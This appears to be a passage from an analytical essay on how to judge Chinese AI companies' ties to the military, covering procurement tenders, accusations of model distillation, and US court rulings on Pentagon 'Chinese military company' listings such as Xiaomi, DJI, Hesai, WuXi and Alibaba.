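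That October, the Jamestown Foundation published Sunny Cheung's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, which analysed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025. It reported that the tenders showed the armed forces adopting DeepSeek's models, and that some powerful military institutions backed their use while others were sceptical. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found its own evidence of military demand for Huawei chips but could not verify all of the tenders.

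The tenders are fairly strong evidence that the military wants DeepSeek's models, but weak evidence that the company cooperates with it, because a contractor can install an open model without asking its developer. The official's claim that DeepSeek provided help beyond its open models would, if true, indicate cooperation, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

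### Who sells AI to the armed forces

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined Chinese military AI contracts and found that established state-owned defence groups were the leading winners, but that many suppliers were newer companies with no declared state ownership. Private ownership therefore does not guarantee that a company stays out of military work. The study also describes Beijing encouraging the armed forces and defence groups to work more closely with civilian firms. There would be little need for this if every firm already took orders from the state.

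*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, among other uses. The requests are a good guide to what the armed forces want, but they do not identify who will supply it.

A more recent study of the hardware, WireScreen (2026), analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and mapped 374 firms behind twenty detailed cases. Over 540 of the records named a particular AI chip. The buyers came from every major branch of the armed forces, including the Cyberspace Force. Costello, the former White House cyber official who wrote the study, found that military buyers increasingly went through intermediaries, shell firms and companies that rent out computing power. American chips were often disguised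 in the records as parts of "domestic" servers.

An AI developer's absence from these records is weak evidence that it does no military work, because an intermediary could hide the connection. A record that names the developer is also ambiguous, since the intermediary may have used a public model without the developer's knowledge. Contracts that the developer itself signed would be the most useful documents.

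### Distillation and who wanted it

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House committees say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

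Showing that someone copied a model is easier than showing who wanted it copied. An American lab can detect accounts that send a suspicious number of questions, though proxies make it harder to identify the customer. The lab could not normally tell from its logs whether an official had asked for the answers.

Lin sees distillation as an extension of the competition between companies in China's home market, and compares it to poaching a competitor's researcher. Any company short of chips would be tempted, because copying a stronger model's answers takes less computing power than working them out. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) notes that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that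 July. That suggests the government approves of distillation, or at least does not mind it, but does not show that the government ordered it.

The number of companies involved also does not show whether the state directed the copying. Six rivals might all copy American models because a ministry told them to, or because each feared falling behind the others. How they collected the models' answers would be better evidence. A ministry in charge would have good reason to collect the answers once and share them, whereas competitors would each pay to collect much the same material. Evidence of pooled accounts or shared data would therefore favour state direction. Without it, commercial copying is the simpler explanation, though the copying breaches the labs' terms in either case.

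Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### How judges review a listing

Judges ask whether the Defense Department rationally explained its decision that a company serves the Chinese military, and whether it had "substantial evidence" for it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. A finding can pass this test even if the judge would have reached the opposite one. Judges defer even more when national security is involved.

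Courts may uphold a listing only for the reason the department gave. The department must therefore have had a defensible reason when it made the decision, because its lawyers cannot supply one later.

### Two facts about Xiaomi

The Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on the earlier list in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from holding its shares. The department's case was a two-page memo, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The memo cited two facts: Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, and a Chinese ministry had honoured its founder, Lei Jun, as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

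Judge Rudolph Contreras found that neither fact adequately supported the memo's conclusion. Competing phone makers also offered 5G and AI, so a company that ignored them would have fallen behind. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the heads of an infant-formula company and a chilli-sauce brand. The evidence was therefore not diagnostic in the sense used earlier. The memo also misquoted the law and never explained how it got from the two facts to its conclusion.

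The two sides also disagreed about what "affiliated" meant. The government argued that a common purpose with the military could be enough. Contreras required effective control or common ownership, and the government did not claim that the military or a ministry owned or controlled Xiaomi. He suspended the listing in March 2021. Two months later the department agreed to remove Xiaomi, according to a law firm's alert, *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021).

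### Why Hesai and DJI lost in 2025

The government's task is easier under Section 1260H, which covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry, including companies that knowingly receive state help through technology programmes begun by military planning bodies. Congress widened the law again in December 2024 and defined "affiliated with" as being in "close formal or informal association", which is similar to the meaning Contreras had rejected.

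Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. In July 2025 it lost *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge held that a company contributes to China's defence industry if its product has "substantial military application or benefit", even if the company sells nothing to the armed forces.

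The same judge ruled against the drone maker DJI that September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) reviews four public grounds for the listing:

| Ground | Main evidence | Was it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | A state-owned group invested an unknown amount in 2018 | No, because ownership requires some control |
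| Ties to the industry ministry | An employee's past research project; help in drafting a drone safety standard | No |
| Presence in a military-civil fusion zone | A 2019 plan to build a centre in Xi'an | No |
| State assistance | Recognition as a National Enterprise Technology Center | Yes |

The department had confused two zones in Xi'an and implied that DJI's headquarters, over 1,000 miles away in Shenzhen, was in one of them. But a company needs to meet only one of the definitions of a military-civil fusion contributor. The NDRC, which has a role in military mobilisation as well as economic planning, had recognised DJI, making it eligible for subsidies and tax breaks. DJI argued that the department had not shown that DJI received them. The judge thought it reasonable to infer that it had, since it had often obtained other subsidies.

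The judge then found that DJI contributed to the defence industry because Russian and Ukrainian forces had fitted its drones with explosives. DJI's rule against combat use did not change his finding. The court upheld the label "Chinese military company" without finding that DJI sold to the Chinese military or obeyed it.

This reasoning could apply to almost any leading AI developer, because capable language models have obvious military uses and large technology companies commonly receive some form of official recognition or subsidy. The label is poor evidence of who sets a company's goals, though it may still help a government decide what to keep out of its own supply chain.

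### The appeals of August 2026

DJI and Hesai both appealed, and the D.C. Circuit reversed at least part of each judgment within a week of each other. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court accepted the inference about state assistance, although DJI was one of 1,636 recognised centres. But the department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, leaving "no publicly stated rationale" for that finding (quoted in DroneLife, 2026). The case went back to the trial judge, who may now examine the classified record, and DJI remains on the list.

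Hesai won on a different point, the fairness of the process. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the department should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it reply before deciding. The court did not decide whether that evidence was good enough. DJI had also complained of unfair process, but it argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to maintain because DJI led the drone market. Hesai relied instead on its automatic exclusion from some government contracts.

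### The 2026 list

On 8 June 2026 the department added 65 entities to the list, 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). They included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent had been on the list since 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In December 2025 three congressional committee chairmen, Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025), had urged the defense secretary to list more companies so that taxpayers would not fund China's military industry.

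The law now requires the U.S. Department of Defense to publish a reason for each listing, but the reasons can be very short. For example, the department says that BYD is affiliated with the industry ministry and is in or affiliated with a military-civil fusion zone, but it does not describe the facts behind either claim. Readers cannot tell whether "affiliated" means involvement in secret weapons research or in a committee on battery standards.

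The first ruling on the evidence behind a June listing went badly for the government. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined the case against WuXi, which develops and makes drugs for other companies. The department claimed that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi through a fund, but according to the department's own sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company, whereas a 5.32% stake would have cost about $850 million.

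The department also claimed that WuXi had conducted research with universities and a hospital linked to the military. The department's source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory for studies that other companies had applied to run. The same source gave the University of Michigan a more direct role, as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities. Boasberg remarked that, by the department's logic, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company. He suspended the listing on 7 August.

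The department's report on WuXi is dated 29 May. The one-sentence justification had first appeared more than three months earlier, in a version of the list that the department quickly withdrew. Earlier drafts of the report may have existed, but the dates raise the possibility that officials reached their conclusion before properly checking the sources.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in California in June. Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports that the company said its board was independent, no director had a military affiliation and its products were not for weapons, defence or intelligence. The argument about its products may not help much under the test from Hesai's case, because a product built for shops and offices can still have a substantial military use. KIRO 7 (2026) reported that Alibaba also complained of unfair process. The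 D.C. Circuit's Hesai ruling supports that complaint but does not bind a court in California.

In July, Judge Eumi Lee temporarily allowed Alibaba to keep its lobbyists despite its listing, Fortune (2026) reported. The Defense Department may not hire contractors whose lobbyists also represent a listed company, so lobbyists had been dropping the Chinese firms. The order does not clear Alibaba of military ties.

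### What a ruling settles

A ruling decides whether a particular listing was lawful, based on the record in that case. Contreras and Boasberg granted temporary injunctions, for which the companies had to show only that they were likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. Boasberg said the department could list WuXi again if it described its evidence accurately and explained why the company met the law's definition.

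A government victory is weak evidence that a company works for the military, because the legal test is so easy for the government to pass. As an invented example, suppose the government would win 90% of cases against companies that do work for the military and 60% of cases against those that do not. If the probability of military work was 50% before the case, a win would raise it to only 60%, while a defeat would lower it to 20%. A defeat caused by careless paperwork would be less informative, but losing under rules that favour the government so heavily is still some evidence that the company does not work for the military.

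The government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. This protects sources, but it also prevents the company from correcting errors in the evidence. The errors in WuXi's case came to light because the company could compare the department's claims with their sources. The department used no classified evidence against WuXi, and in Xiaomi's case it planned to rely only on its two facts. In DJI's case, the classified evidence may be decisive, or it may be no better than the public claim about Xi'an.

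The listings that reach court are also probably weaker than average, because a company with well-documented military contracts has little reason to sue. The department's mistakes about WuXi do not imply that it was equally wrong about the aviation group that supposedly owned part of WuXi.

### Listing every company or only some

Lin warns that indiscriminate listing could do "Beijing's consolidation work for it". A company that loses foreign customers, investors and suppliers has to replace them at home, where state bodies provide much of the money and computing power. WuXi, for example, earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers and 15% from China. If it lost all its American business and nothing else changed, China's share would rise to half. MiniMax, which makes most of its sales abroad, could be similarly exposed. But nobody has shown that listing has made an AI developer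 more dependent on the state, and China's own limits on foreign capital also increase that dependence.

Uniform listing also removes a reason to refuse military work. For a company deciding whether to take a military contract, the deterrent is roughly

$$(p_{\text{military}} - p_{\text{civilian}}) \times \text{cost of being listed}$$

where the two probabilities are its chances of being listed with and without the contract. Suppose they are 60% and 10%, and a listing would cost the company $1 billion. The deterrent is then $500 million. If Washington lists every Chinese company, both probabilities are 100% and the deterrent is zero. Mistakes like the one about WuXi also weaken it, because they raise the risk for companies that stay away from the military.

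Defenders of broad listing reply that a selective list encourages evasion. The Defense Department told the D.C. Circuit in Hesai's case that companies warned of a listing might spin off new entities or conceal their owners. The court found no specific reason to expect this of Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list. The worry is reasonable in general, given the shell firms that Costello found. If a company could hide its military contract so well that the contract raised its chance of being listed only from 10% to 15%, the deterrent would shrink to $50 million.

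The law already allows selective listing. DJI complained that the department had not listed Volkswagen and Nissan, even though, it said, both held the same Chinese recognition and made products with military uses. The D.C. Circuit replied that the department had never considered those companies and so had not treated them inconsistently. Officials can therefore start with the companies that have the closest ties to the state, as Lin recommends, but they can also make poor choices about which companies to list.

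Companies can also evade a uniform list. Naming Alibaba, Baidu and every other well-known developer would not catch a shell company newly registered to buy servers for the Cyberspace Force. Investigators would still have to trace the purchase to its final user to find that company.
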